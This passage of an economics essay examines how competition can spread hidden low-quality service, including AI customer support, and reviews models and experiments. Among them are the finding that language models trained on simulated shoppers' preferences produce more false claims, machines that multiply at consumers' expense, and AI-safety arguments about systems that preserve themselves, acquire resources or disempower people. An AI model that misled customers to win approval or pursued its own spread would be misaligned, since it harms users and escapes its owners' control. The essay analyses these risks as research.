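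As the cheap routine takes over, the price falls towards 6, so customers eventually receive the whole saving of 2 per unit. If the firms instead hold the price at 10 and spend their margins on advertising and sales staff, customers receive none of it. Selection can favor the cheap routine in either case.

### Customers who leave

So far, no customer has left because of bad support. Suppose that, for each customer it serves, the cheap firm leaves d more problems unsolved per year than the careful firm, and that a share q of the victims leave. Its growth advantage falls by d × q. The cheap routine therefore gains ground only if

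0.2 > d × q

A broadband company might plausibly fail an extra 30 of every 100 customers in a year, because many customers need help. In that case d is 0.3, and the cheap routine loses once more than two thirds of the victims leave. An insurer whose software wrongly refuses claims may affect far fewer people, because few policyholders make a large claim in any one year. If it fails an extra 2 of every 100 customers, d is 0.02.

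| Extra failures per 100 customers a year | Victims who leave | Net growth advantage | Years to go from 5% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | None | 0.20 | 15 |
| 30 | One third | 0.10 | 29 |
| 30 | Two thirds | 0 | Never |
| 30 | All | −0.10 | Never |
| 2 | All | 0.18 | 16 |

Angry customers can punish a firm only as often as it fails them, so they have little power over a service they rarely use. Suppose each policyholder makes one serious claim every ten years. An insurer that wrongly refused all of these claims would wrong 10 of every 100 customers a year. Even if all of those customers left, the insurer would still have a growth advantage of 0.1 over one that paid every claim. It would still win, and the departures would delay its win by less than two years.

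The insurance row assumes that the insurer also saves 2 per customer each year. With only 2 extra refusals per 100 customers, each refusal would have to save it 100, which is ten years of premiums at a price of 10. This is plausible if the insurer refuses to cover a long hospital stay, whereas a broadband company could not save ten years of subscriptions by leaving one router broken. Firms that provide rarely used services can save a lot this way while harming few customers.

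The rule counts only the victims. At 2 failures per 100 customers, each victim would have to lead nine other people to leave as well to stop the insurer. Ordinary conversation seems unlikely to achieve that, but a newspaper investigation or an employer that chooses the insurance for its whole staff might.

The rule also assumes that customers who leave a firm spread across the market in proportion to the firms' sizes, so some return to the firm they left. If they all go to the careful firm instead, and that firm fails nobody, the cheap firm still grows from a small share under the same condition. But it never takes the whole market, because some of the customers it fails keep moving to the careful firm. With 30 failures per 100 and one third of victims leaving, its share stops growing at 50%, and in the insurance case at 90%.

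### Copying a rival and buying the same software

A routine can also spread without any firm growing, because firms copy each other. Alchian expected this under uncertainty. A manager who cannot calculate the best action looks at what successful firms have in common and does the same. He called many customary business rules "codified imitations of observed success". Imitation also gives managers some protection, since mistakes made while innovating are harder to excuse.

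Hodgson and Knudsen point out that habits pass between people through visible behavior, and that the states of mind behind the behavior may differ. Broadband companies could copy each other in a similar way. A rival may learn that the cheap firm's support costs have fallen and that 75% of its chats never reach staff, but it cannot easily learn how many routers still don't work. If the cheap firm did have a reviewer who called customers back, the rival might copy the cost cuts and leave out the reviewer.

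Software makes routines easier to copy. A firm that wanted to imitate a rival's call center once had to hire and train people, and would have got some of it wrong. Now it can buy the same system from the same vendor, often with the same default settings. The vendor has a strong incentive to sell to both firms. For example, naviHealth, whose software predicts how much care patients will need, sold to competing insurers.

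Suppose that each year, firms serving 10% of the market still held by careful firms buy the cheap system. Even if no firm grows at another's expense, the system goes from 5% to 50% of the market in 6.4 years. With the growth advantage of 0.2 as well, it takes about 4 years, compared with 15 from growth alone. Copying has an especially large effect at the start, when the cheap firm is too small for its own growth to add much market share.

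As copying spreads, customers also lose their means of punishing the firm. Leaving a bad firm helps only if there is a better one to join. Once all the large companies use the same system, no firm fails its customers more often than the others, so d is zero. Frustrated customers may still switch, but their switching no longer gives any firm an advantage.

Evolutionary economists such as Dosi, Pereira and Virgillito accordingly treat learning within firms and market selection between them as the two main drivers of change in an industry. An equation that the geneticist George Price devised for biology separates the two. Let zᵢ be the number of unsolved problems per 100 customers at firm i, and let sᵢ be its market share. Primes mark the values one year later, and Z is the industry average. Then

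Z′ − Z = Σ(s′ᵢ − sᵢ)zᵢ + Σs′ᵢ(z′ᵢ − zᵢ)

The first sum, the selection effect, comes from changes in market share while every firm keeps its old failure rate. It is positive when firms with more unsolved problems tend to grow faster. The second sum comes from changes inside firms, such as buying a new system.

In the broadband example, if the cheap routine leaves 40 problems unsolved per 100 customers, the careful one leaves 10, and the cheap firm has 5% of the market, the average is 11.5 unsolved problems per 100 customers. Several careful firms share the other 95%. Over a year, the cheap firm's share rises to 6.04%, which adds 0.31 to the average. At the end of the year, a careful firm that began with 10% of the market switches to the cheap routine, which adds another 2.97. The average is then 14.8, and selection, meaning the cheap firm's gain in market share, accounts for less than a tenth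 of the increase.

Competition may have had more influence than this suggests. The careful firm might have switched only after losing customers to a cheaper rival, but the equation would still count the whole effect of the switch as change within a firm. A positive selection effect also doesn't prove that bad support caused the growth. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes how harmful traits can "hitchhike" alongside useful ones. Terrible support, for example, might spread because the firm that provides it also has a fast network.

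### How strongly markets select

The 15-year calculation assumes that each unit of margin adds 0.1 to a firm's growth. The actual link seems weaker in many industries. Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019) note that the pure replicator model has found little empirical support. They extend it to firms that depend on partners further up or down the supply chain, and in their simulations weak firms sometimes expand because their partners are strong. A broadband company with bad support and an excellent network supplier might grow this way.

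Researchers have also long observed that firms' growth looks close to random. Under Gibrat's law, large and small firms grow at the same average percentage rate. This is puzzling if some firms are consistently better than others. *Systematic Differences and Random Rates* offers an explanation in which firms with lower costs gain larger market shares but then limit their output, because selling more would lower the price they receive. Their advantage may appear as faster growth early in the industry's history and afterwards only as larger size. If that is right, the cheap broadband company might grow from 5% of the market to, say, 30% and then stay there.

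Dosi, Moschella, Pugliese and Tamagni (2015), in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, studied manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They found that most productivity growth came from improvements within firms, and relatively little from productive firms expanding at the expense of others. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors explained only a small part of its growth. This is evidence against strong selection, at least over the span of years such data cover.

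Part of the explanation may be that economists were looking for selection on the wrong thing. In *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) used data on both prices and physical quantities from American plants that made fairly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar. Most earlier work had measured productivity by revenue, which mixes a plant's efficiency with the price it can charge. When they separated the two, they found that markets selected for profitability rather than productivity. Efficient plants survived more often, but demand for a plant's output had a larger effect on survival.

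The distinction matters when quality is hidden. The cheap broadband company is more productive when measured by revenue, because it earns 10 for every 6 it spends, while its rival earns 10 for every 8. Its accounts do not show the problems it leaves unsolved. If the company gained market share, official statistics could record a productivity gain. However, Foster and colleagues chose products whose quality varies little, so their results do not show how often a firm profits by giving customers less.

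Selection can also be noisy enough to favor weaker firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which performance depends on both skill and luck. If luck tends to persist and is occasionally extreme, over time the very best results come mostly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms. The same article reports simulations by Carroll and Harrison in which competition took a very long time to settle, and weaker strategies often survived if they had become established early.

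In the broadband example, a weaker link between margin and growth makes the cheap firm slower to spread and much easier to stop. If each unit of margin adds only 0.02 to yearly growth, a fifth of the original figure, the cheap firm's growth advantage falls to 0.04. It then needs 74 years to go from 5% to half the market, even if no customer ever leaves. With 30 extra failures per 100 customers, it loses market share if more than 13% of the affected customers leave, compared with two thirds before.

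The insurer gains market share even if every victim leaves, but with a net advantage of 0.02 it would take almost 150 years to reach half the market. Over any period that matters to today's policyholders, nearly all of any decline in claims handling would have to come from firms changing their own routines, by copying a competitor or buying the same software.

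## Models in which competition acts on a proxy

The replicator equation takes each routine's growth rate as given and assumes that nobody inside the firms reacts to competitive pressure. One formal model adds people who care about the goal as well as the proxy, and another adds AI systems that build copies of themselves.

### People who care about the goal

*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates 100 people who compete on a proxy, as scientists compete on publications. They could also be support agents whom a company ranks by closed cases.

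Each person has a practice, a learned way of working that serves the proxy and the goal to different degrees. The model treats a practice as a direction. Let γ be the angle between the direction that serves the proxy and the direction that serves the goal. A person whose practice lies at an angle θ from the proxy, and who puts in effort e, produces

proxy output = e cos θ

goal output = e cos(γ − θ)

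The angle γ measures how far the proxy diverges from the goal. At 0° the two coincide. At 45°, the main case, effort spent only on the proxy advances the goal about 71% as much as the same effort aimed directly at the goal. At 90° effort spent only on the proxy does nothing for the goal, and beyond 90° it sets the goal back.

In each round, people first adjust their effort to raise their utility:

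utility = g × goal output + reward from competition − e²/t

Here g is how much a person cares about the goal, and t is talent, which makes effort easier. The reward depends on how far the person's proxy output is above or below a survival threshold, and a shortfall lowers it 2.25 times as much as an equal surplus raises it. The level of competition, c, is the share of people below the threshold, so at c = 0.9 only the top 10% survive.

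In the next step, selection, people below the threshold may lose their place. A newcomer who takes a place copies a randomly chosen winner's practice with a small error, but does not inherit talent. Selection depends only on proxy output, so it never responds directly to the goal.

| Parameter | Main values | What it mostly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between proxy and goal, γ | 0°, 45°, 90° | Where practices settle |
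| Care for the goal, g | 0 or 1 | Where practices settle |
| Competition, c | 0.1 to 0.9 | How fast they settle |
| Yearly-style risk of removal for losers, p | 10% per round | How fast they settle |
| Copying error, m | 2° | Little, in the main runs |
| Talent, t | Average 10, standard deviation 1 | Spread of effort |

When nobody cared about the goal, a moderate competition level of about 0.6 served it best over 100 rounds. Competition made people work harder up to that level, but beyond it many gave up, especially those with goal-oriented practices, who needed more effort to reach the threshold. Some talented losers contributed more to the goal than many winners. Practices also drifted towards the proxy, and drifted faster under stronger competition. With γ at 90°, proxy output still peaked at a competition level of about 0.6, but goal output peaked at a much lower level, so a manager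 who watched only the proxy would choose too much competition.

Braganza then gave everyone a moderate concern for the goal (g = 1) and ran the model for 10,000 rounds. The drift stopped before people served only the proxy, at about the same point for every level of competition. Stronger competition only made practices reach it sooner. The best level of competition fell to about 0.2.

The reason is easier to see in a simplified version of the model, where people earn a fixed reward of 1 per unit of proxy output instead of competing for rank. With g = 1, talent of 10 and γ = 45°, a person's best effort is 5 × [cos(45° − θ) + cos θ].

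| Practice angle θ | Effort | Proxy output | Goal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (proxy only) | 8.54 | 8.54 | 6.04 |
| 11.25° | 9.06 | 8.89 | 7.53 |
| 22.5° | 9.24 | 8.54 | 8.54 |
| 45° (goal only) | 8.54 | 6.04 | 8.54 |

The person at 11.25° scores higher on the proxy than someone who serves only the proxy, because work that does some good is more satisfying and so this person works harder. If g were zero, this effect would disappear and the person who serves only the proxy would win. In an earlier model by Smaldino and McElreath, which left out personal motivation, practices did drift until they served only the proxy.

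Braganza calls the resting point "lock-in" because people stay stuck with practices that serve the goal poorly, even though they value the goal. The resting point was roughly twice as far from serving only the proxy when people could choose their practices as well as their effort. Staff who have some freedom in how they handle a case may therefore protect quality better than staff who must follow a script.

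Replacing staff with AI systems could remove this protection. In the model, concern for the goal limits the drift by making people work harder, but an AI system doesn't reduce its effort when the work is pointless. Helpfulness trained into the system would not change its effort, so it could limit the drift only by changing how the system handles cases.

Braganza did not fit the model to any industry, so the figures of 0.6 and 0.2 are not recommendations. The reward curve comes from research on individuals, but the main effects persisted with a simple win-or-lose reward, which may suit companies better. The more serious limitation for markets is that the model has no customers who might discover the bad service and leave. Braganza also notes that competition may not eliminate firms with bad internal incentives if the market itself selects on a faulty proxy.

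### Machines that build machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines. Each firm runs one machine and decides how much electricity to give it, but the machine's AI decides how to split the output. An AI of type h puts the first h units into new machines and the rest into consumer goods, and it installs a copy of itself in every machine it builds.

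The economy needs each machine to build exactly one replacement, so the efficient AI has h = 1. If a machine's electricity yields 3 units of output, it builds one machine and makes 2 units of consumer goods. An AI with h = 1.01 would build 1.01 machines and make 1.99 units of consumer goods. After 100 generations of equal treatment, each such machine would have about 2.7 descendants, compared with one for a machine with h = 1.

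Suppose a coding error creates a few machines of this kind. Whether they spread depends on what buyers can find out about them.

If buyers can identify every AI perfectly, each type can have its own price. The efficient economy can then survive, because buyers can refuse to pay anything for a machine with h above 1. A firm that owns one would have to produce worthless copies before it got any consumer goods, so it gives the machine too little electricity to multiply. But Ely and Szentes also find an equilibrium in which all the machines sell at the same price and the faulty ones spread, even though everyone can recognize them.

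If buyers can't tell the machines apart at all, the faulty ones fetch the same price and get the same electricity as the others, so they multiply faster. In the only stable outcome, machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

In the third case, buyers observe performance imperfectly. Before buying a machine, they see a signal equal to the number of machines its producer built, plus a random error no larger than some limit a. Ely and Szentes prove that, however small the error, the only stable economy is the one without consumption, the same outcome as when buyers have no knowledge of performance.

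### Why small deviations escape

When all machines are normal, every signal between 1 − a and 1 + a is consistent with a normal machine, and buyers have no reason to pay less for any of them. A machine that builds 1 + δ copies gives itself away only when its signal exceeds 1 + a. Ely and Szentes make the worst assumption for the faulty machines, which is that the market destroys all the offspring whenever this happens. Even then, the faulty line grows in each generation by a factor of at least

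(1 + δ) × (1 − probability of an abnormal signal)

The advantage from extra copies is proportional to δ. The risk of detection grows more slowly at first, because errors close to the limit are rare. For example, if errors never exceed 0.1 and become steadily rarer towards that limit, the probability of an abnormal signal is 50δ² for small deviations.

| Extra copies, δ | Chance of an abnormal signal | Growth per generation |
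|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.125% | +0.37% |
| 1% | 0.5% | +0.50% |
| 2% | 2% | −0.04% |
| 5% | 12.5% | −8.1% |

Halving the deviation from 1% to 0.5% halves the reproductive advantage but cuts the risk of detection to a quarter. The expected penalty shrinks faster than the advantage, so the advantage always outweighs it when the deviation is small enough.

Better monitoring still greatly slows the spread of faulty machines. If the errors were ten times smaller, the largest deviation that could spread would fall from about 2% to 0.02%. At these worst-case growth rates, a faulty line that starts as one machine in a thousand would take about 1,400 generations to reach half the economy with the larger errors, and about 140,000 with the smaller ones. Ely and Szentes prove which economies are stable but do not model the path from one to another, so the catastrophe could be too far off to matter.

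The proof also depends on large errors becoming rare gradually. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that built 1% more copies would produce an abnormal signal 5% of the time. If the market destroyed the machine's offspring whenever this happened, its line would shrink by about 4% per generation. A test whose error has a sharp limit can therefore catch small deviations that it would miss if large errors became rare gradually.

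### From self-copying machines to purchased software

When the model is applied to a broadband company, its least realistic assumption is that AI systems copy themselves. Ely and Szentes present this as a simplification and cite the use of AI to train other AI as an existing example. But a support system spreads to another company only if a manager there buys it, and that manager can cancel the contract or ask engineers to change the system. In the model, people control only the electricity and cannot edit the software. Consumers own the firms but have no influence on what they do.

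If an AI support system gives up on cases slightly earlier, the company saves money roughly in proportion to the reduction in effort, while customers can hardly tell the small decline in quality from ordinary bad luck. Small cuts may therefore spread among companies where a large one would drive customers away. They can also add up if customers judge the service by what other companies currently offer, because that standard falls too.

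The model's catastrophic ending applies less readily to AI systems that cut support costs. In the model, whatever a machine diverts from consumers immediately becomes another machine that does the same. A dollar saved on support helps the system spread only if the company reinvests it or competitors notice the saving and copy it. A company also can't save more on support than it already spends.

The model is too optimistic in one respect. In it, a faulty machine leaves the firm that bought it with fewer goods to sell, so firms have a reason to avoid such machines if they can recognize them. Hidden low quality harms the firm's customers instead, so a broadband company could know exactly how many cases its AI system abandons and still prefer that system. Making AI systems transparent to the companies that buy them protects those companies, but it protects customers only if they, or someone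 acting for them, also get the information.

### Language models trained to win customers

Experiments with language models offer some evidence on what happens when a system learns from customers' choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

In the sales task, a model received a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated shoppers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, chose between them. The model then trained on the pitch most shoppers preferred. A variant called text feedback also trained it to predict the shoppers' comments. El and Zou tested the trained models against the originals on new products, candidates and news stories, 1,024 of each. GPT-4o checked the texts for false or harmful content.

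The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original.

| Task and model | Win rate | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
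| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False content increased in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone when the description did not mention silicone. Populist language in the election messages and encouragement of unsafe behavior in the posts also increased in both models.

The evidence is weakest for sales, the task closest to the broadband example. Llama's increase was about three more misleading pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false claims increased even though its sales barely did, so they can't have been a trade-off for higher sales. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales from one training method with a 14% rise in misrepresentation from the other, which makes the trade-off look neater than it was. The strongest result is for Qwen on social media,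 where posts with false content rose from about 17 to 49. But Llama became more accurate on the same task and won more often.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). This suggests the simulated shoppers were a reasonable guide to what appeals to real ones. But neither group ever received the product, so nobody could return it or warn others. The experiment therefore assumes that quality stays hidden forever. It also has no firms that grow or shrink, which makes it evidence about how an AI system comes to serve a proxy, not about market selection.

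*CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated a population of web documents competing over time for a high ranking from an AI search system. In each round, one model ranked the documents, and a statistical procedure picked out the five features, such as length or the number of headings, that best distinguished the top 10%. Another model then rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to match the top 10% on those features, with instructions to preserve the facts. A third model judged quality. The simulation ran for 20 rounds in six subject areas, including retail, news and debate.

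The researchers measured how closely a document's resemblance to the winners tracked its quality. The correlation fell in all six areas, by an average of 0.068 and a range of 0.018 to 0.107. In retail, it fell from 0.110 to 0.063. When the researchers had the documents rewritten towards randomly chosen features instead, the correlation rose by 0.001 in retail and 0.014 in debate, and fell by 0.036 in news. In the main experiment, it fell by 0.047, 0.065 and 0.104 in those areas. Imitating the winners therefore seems to have weakened the proxy more than rewriting alone did.

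Quality itself hardly changed, however, and even rose in retail. A proxy can become a worse guide to quality without the product getting worse. The correlations were weak from the start. The ranking system also never changed, whereas a real search company could respond to such tactics.

One possible reason for the milder result is that the rewriting model in CHASE had a short list of features to change, while El and Zou trained their models on whatever won. If so, a company could avoid some of the harm by limiting what its AI system may change in pursuit of a target. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to settle this.

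### Arguments about advanced AI

Writers on AI safety have made broader arguments based on competition, mostly without formal models. The arguments often sound similar but rest on different assumptions about buyers.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) comes closest to the hidden-quality argument. Christiano argues that machine learning makes it easier to achieve goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading a customer, than goals that they can't, such as helping the customer decide well. Corporations pursue profit as a measure of the value they deliver, but eventually they earn much of it by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. At first people notice the problems and improve the measures, but the systems gradually become too complex for them to do so.

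*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies hand over management to AI because those that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other and eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water. Meanwhile, buyers get plentiful goods at very low prices, which makes harm hard to show under competition law based on consumer welfare. The products need not have hidden defects, and even perfectly informed buyers might keep buying them because the damage falls outside the purchase.

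According to Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) examines how competition among AI developers can favor systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Such systems can spread only if buyers overlook these tendencies or gain enough from the systems to tolerate them. Lo and Zhao also summarize the "gradual disempowerment" argument of Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in which growing reliance on AI slowly erodes human influence. Even buyers who judged quality perfectly could lose influence this way if companies came to depend less on their money and labor.

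Evidence that customers can't assess AI support is therefore much more relevant to Christiano's argument than to Critch's. Better information would help customers who can't judge quality, but it would do little for people companies no longer need.

### Selection by customers and owners

Competition also favors AI systems that do what people want. Customers choose products they like, and owners replace systems that waste their money. Competition may force companies to produce efficiently, but owners don't have to spend the proceeds on more production. If their AI systems follow instructions, owners who want clean water can pay for it.

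This is a good reply to the claim that AI systems will pursue their own growth at their owners' expense. It is less convincing when companies stop checking their systems because checks slow them down. It also barely addresses cases where owners profit from leaving customers without help.

For customers, the reply depends on how well they can tell good service from bad. Lo and Zhao make this precise in a model of competing families of AI systems. A copy of a system can use part of its resources, a fraction c, to serve people, or it can use everything to replicate. People reward copies that serve them with probability s and copies that do not with probability 1 − s. The reward is worth B, measured as a share of a copy's normal yield. Competition favors copies that always serve people if

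(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

Suppose good service uses up 10% of a copy's resources. If people always recognize good service, a reward of 10% is enough to offset this. If they are right 75% of the time, the reward has to be 20%, and at 55% it has to be 100%. If they are right only half the time, no reward is large enough, because bad systems receive it as often as good ones. Customers who choose between the two broadband companies without information about support are in this position.

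The general benefits a system produces do not make up for inaccurate rewards. For example, a system that makes people richer may increase their spending on AI, but its competitors receive that money too.

When a fault disables a whole family of systems at once, people may also reward good service by restoring the systems that served them well. Good service then works as insurance, so some of it can survive even if it has no net benefit in normal times. The effect is small when such disasters are rare. With a 2% chance of a disaster in each generation, a 10% cost of good service, no other rewards and systems that cannot recover by themselves, people have to identify good service correctly more than 85% of the time for any of it to survive. Even with perfect accuracy, systems would serve people only 20% of the time.

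People also have to check quality. Lo and Zhao find that selection among people can work against checking, because those who check put in the effort while everyone shares the benefit. For example, a customer might spend an evening testing two companies' support before signing up. If the companies respond by improving their service, customers who never tested anything gain just as much.

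## When buyers can drive out bad quality

Customers who can't tell good service from bad can protect themselves by paying less for all of it, but this may drive out the good service. George Akerlof showed how in his 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. Suppose that owners value their cars at anything from $0 to $2,000, spread evenly, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Every car should then be sold. But buyers can't see which cars are good, so all cars sell at the same price. At $1,500, owners who value their cars at more than that keep them. The cars still on offer are worth $750 on average to their owners and $1,125 to buyers, so nobody will pay $1,500. If the price falls to $1,125, more owners of good cars keep them. At any price, the cars for sale are worth on average at most three quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

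A broadband company, unlike a car owner, chooses its quality. Suppose careful service costs 8 to provide and is worth 10 to customers, while cheap service costs 6 and is worth 7. Customers who can't tell them apart will pay something between 7 and 10, depending on how common careful service is. If a third of the service on sale is careful, they will pay 8, which just covers the cost of careful service. If the share is any lower, careful service loses money and leaves the market. Cheap service survives because it is still worth more than it costs. Customers and firms together then gain 1 per unit, instead of the 2 they would have gained from careful service.

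Buyers can avoid this outcome if something lets them reward the careful firm, or if something makes cheating expensive for the other one.

### Reputation and the detection lag

The oldest remedy is the customer's threat to buy elsewhere. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this threat is enough without courts. They made the generous assumptions that customers buy repeatedly and tell each other everything, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period.

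Even then, firms cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good service. An honest firm makes no profit at that price, so it has no future profits to lose by cheating. To keep firms honest, customers have to pay more than good service costs, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". The smallest margin that makes honesty worthwhile is called the reputation premium.

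The premium depends on the detection lag, the time between a cut in quality and the moment buyers notice and react. Let m be the careful firm's margin and s the amount it would save per unit by cutting quality. If it stays honest, it earns m every year forever. If it cheats, it earns m + s until customers notice after T years, and nothing after that. At an interest rate r, the years after T account for a fraction 1/(1 + r)ᵀ of the present value of a permanent income. Honesty therefore pays at least as well as cheating if

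m ≥ (m + s) × [1 − 1/(1 + r)ᵀ]

which simplifies to

m ≥ s × [(1 + r)ᵀ − 1]

The right-hand side is the reputation premium. In the two-firm example, cutting quality saves 2 per unit. At 10% interest, the premium rises quickly with the lag.

| Detection lag | Reputation premium | Lowest price at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.02 | 8.02 |
| 1 year | 0.20 | 8.20 |
| 2 years | 0.42 | 8.42 |
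| 5 years | 1.22 | 9.22 |
| 7.3 years | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 10 years | 3.19 | 11.19 |

At a price of 10, cheating is profitable only if customers take more than 7.3 years to react. It is therefore unlikely to be profitable in broadband support, since a customer with a dead connection notices within a day. It could be profitable in insurance, where a policyholder may go ten years without a serious claim. If careful service is worth only 10 to customers, no price they would accept is high enough to keep a firm honest for that long.

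The 7.3-year limit also assumes a patient owner and the loss of every customer. At 20% interest the limit falls to 3.8 years. If only some customers leave after the cheating is discovered, the firm keeps its larger margin on those who stay. At a price of 10, cheating is then profitable even with instant detection, unless at least half of the customers leave. The result therefore depends heavily on Klein and Leffler's assumption that everyone hears about every case. Reputation works best in tight-knit communities, as the essay *Baumol's Sawdust* observes, but the customers of a national broadband company rarely know each other.

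A known end date is even worse. Klein and Leffler point out that no premium can keep a firm honest in its last period, because it has no later sales to lose. If customers know when that period is, they expect cheating then and won't pay a premium. The firm then has no reason to be honest in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first. Uncertainty about the end date can prevent this.

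Reputation is an imperfect remedy even when it operates. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that sellers who set their quality once and for all choose a lower level than they would if buyers were fully informed, because they are rewarded for quality only after a delay. Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, finds that the price premium for high quality also compensates firms for building a reputation. A new careful firm may have to provide good service for some time before anyone will pay extra for it, so a high margin later does not necessarily indicate weak competition.

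### Price competition and the premium

Suppose a rival's offer forces the careful firm to cut its price from 10 to 8.5. Its margin falls from 2 to 0.5, while the saving from cutting quality is still 2. Cheating is now profitable if customers take more than 2.3 years to notice, down from 7.3. At 8.5, it is also profitable unless at least four fifths of customers leave. Price competition can thus remove a firm's good reason to maintain its support, even if its managers and customers stay the same.

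In Klein and Leffler's model, customers know what good service costs and can work out the lowest price at which a firm would stay honest. If that price is 9.22, a firm that promises careful service for 8.5 attracts no customers, because nobody believes it. Firms then compete in other ways, for instance by spending on a logo, an expensive sign or a luxurious shop. This spending works as collateral, because the firm loses the value of what it bought if customers leave. By this reasoning, price competition erodes the premium that keeps firms honest only if customers know too little about costs to be suspicious of a low price.

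AI makes such suspicion harder to apply. Suppose one firm's AI system solves customers' problems and lowers the cost of careful service from 8 to 7. At a price of 8.5, this firm has a margin of 1.5 and could save only 1 by cutting quality to the level of the cheap firm. It would stay honest as long as customers would notice the cut within 9.6 years. Another firm charging the same price, but still paying 8 for careful service, would be tempted to cut quality if customers took more than 2.3 years to notice. A customer who sees only the price can't tell whether a firm has become more efficient or is about to cut quality.

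Klein and Leffler consider customers who are unsure about costs, and suggest that heavy advertising can reassure them. A firm that has visibly spent a lot on its name must be earning a margin it does not want to lose. This is persuasive when buyers detect low quality quickly, but when detection is slow, a firm that cuts quality can afford the bigger campaign, so advertising no longer distinguishes it from firms that maintain quality.

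A minimum quality standard helps because it limits how much a firm can save by cutting quality. If a regulator banned the worst forms of support, so that cheating saved 1 instead of 2, the premium for a five-year lag would fall from 1.22 to 0.61. The careful firm could then match a price of 8.7 and still have reason to stay honest.

Low prices can also reduce quality without any cheating. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two firms that adapt a large AI model to a specialized use, such as legal advice, and sell the result. Lower prices leave each firm with less to gain from improving its version. In the model, policies that strengthen price competition help consumers only when computing or data-preparation costs are high, whereas policies that strengthen competition on quality always help them.

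### Disclosure

The careful firm could also publish its results. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that this can reveal every firm's quality, even that of firms that would rather say nothing. Suppose four broadband companies solve 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% of their customers' problems, and any of them can prove its figure at no cost. If all are silent, customers assume the average, 67.5%, so the best company gains by publishing. Customers now assume that the remaining three solve 60% on average, so the company with 80% publishes too. The average for the last two is 50%, so the company with 60% also publishes. Only the worst company is still silent, and customers can infer from its silence that it solves the fewest problems.

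This chain holds only if the figures are true and comparable, and vendors' counts of "resolutions" may not be. Publishing the figures must also be cheap, and customers must understand them and treat a vendor's failure to publish as a bad sign.

*AI as a Credence Good* (Zhang, Li and Bao, 2026) focuses on this last condition. In its model, two generative AI providers each choose between a reliable system and an unreliable one. The reliable system is slower and costs more to develop and run. All users notice price and speed. A provider can buy a truthful certificate of reliability, but only some users understand it, and the rest ignore reliability when they choose.

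Suppose the reliable system's fewer errors are worth 3 to each user, its slowness reduces that value by 0.5, and it costs 1 more to run. Each user it serves then adds 1.5 to the total benefit, before development costs. If only half of users understand the certificate, the average user sees an advantage of 1.5 from reliability, less 0.5 for slowness. The remaining 1 just covers the extra running cost. Nothing is left to pay for development, so the provider won't build the reliable system even if development is quite cheap. Users who ignored the certificate would have benefited as much as the others, but their choices gave the provider no reason to serve them.

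Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap", in which both providers sell the unreliable system even though people would be better off overall if one of them sold the reliable one. In the example, where the reliable system would serve half of users, the trap exists for any development cost up to 0.75 per user in the market. Clearer certificates would help because more users would understand them. Banning the unreliable system would also work, but both providers would then have to pay for development, and people who only want a quick first draft would lose a cheap tool.

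Users in the model buy only once, so they never learn from a bad answer and switch. The model is therefore most relevant where users take a very long time to detect bad answers. It suits AI legal advice better than a support chat about a broken router.

### Flaws that rivals have no reason to expose

When a cheap firm hides its bad support, a careful rival might not expose it, for a reason Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson explained in 2006. They studied "shrouded attributes", features such as the price of printer ink that firms hide although they could easily reveal them. Some buyers don't think about the ink and pay too much for it, and sellers use that money to lower the price of the printer. Buyers who do think about it buy the cheap printer and avoid the expensive ink. A rival that exposes the price of the ink teaches more buyers to do the same, and they have no reason to buy from the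 rival.

The same could happen with AI support. Suppose customers of the cheap firms can get a person to fix their problem if they insist three times. Serving a customer who insists costs the firm 8, the same as at the careful firm, and serving one who accepts the chatbot's answer costs 6. If a quarter of customers know about insisting, the average cost is 6.5, and competition among the cheap firms could bring the price down to that level. If the time and annoyance of insisting are equivalent to paying 0.5 more, an informed customer then gets careful service for a total of 7, while the careful firm cannot sell it for less than 8.

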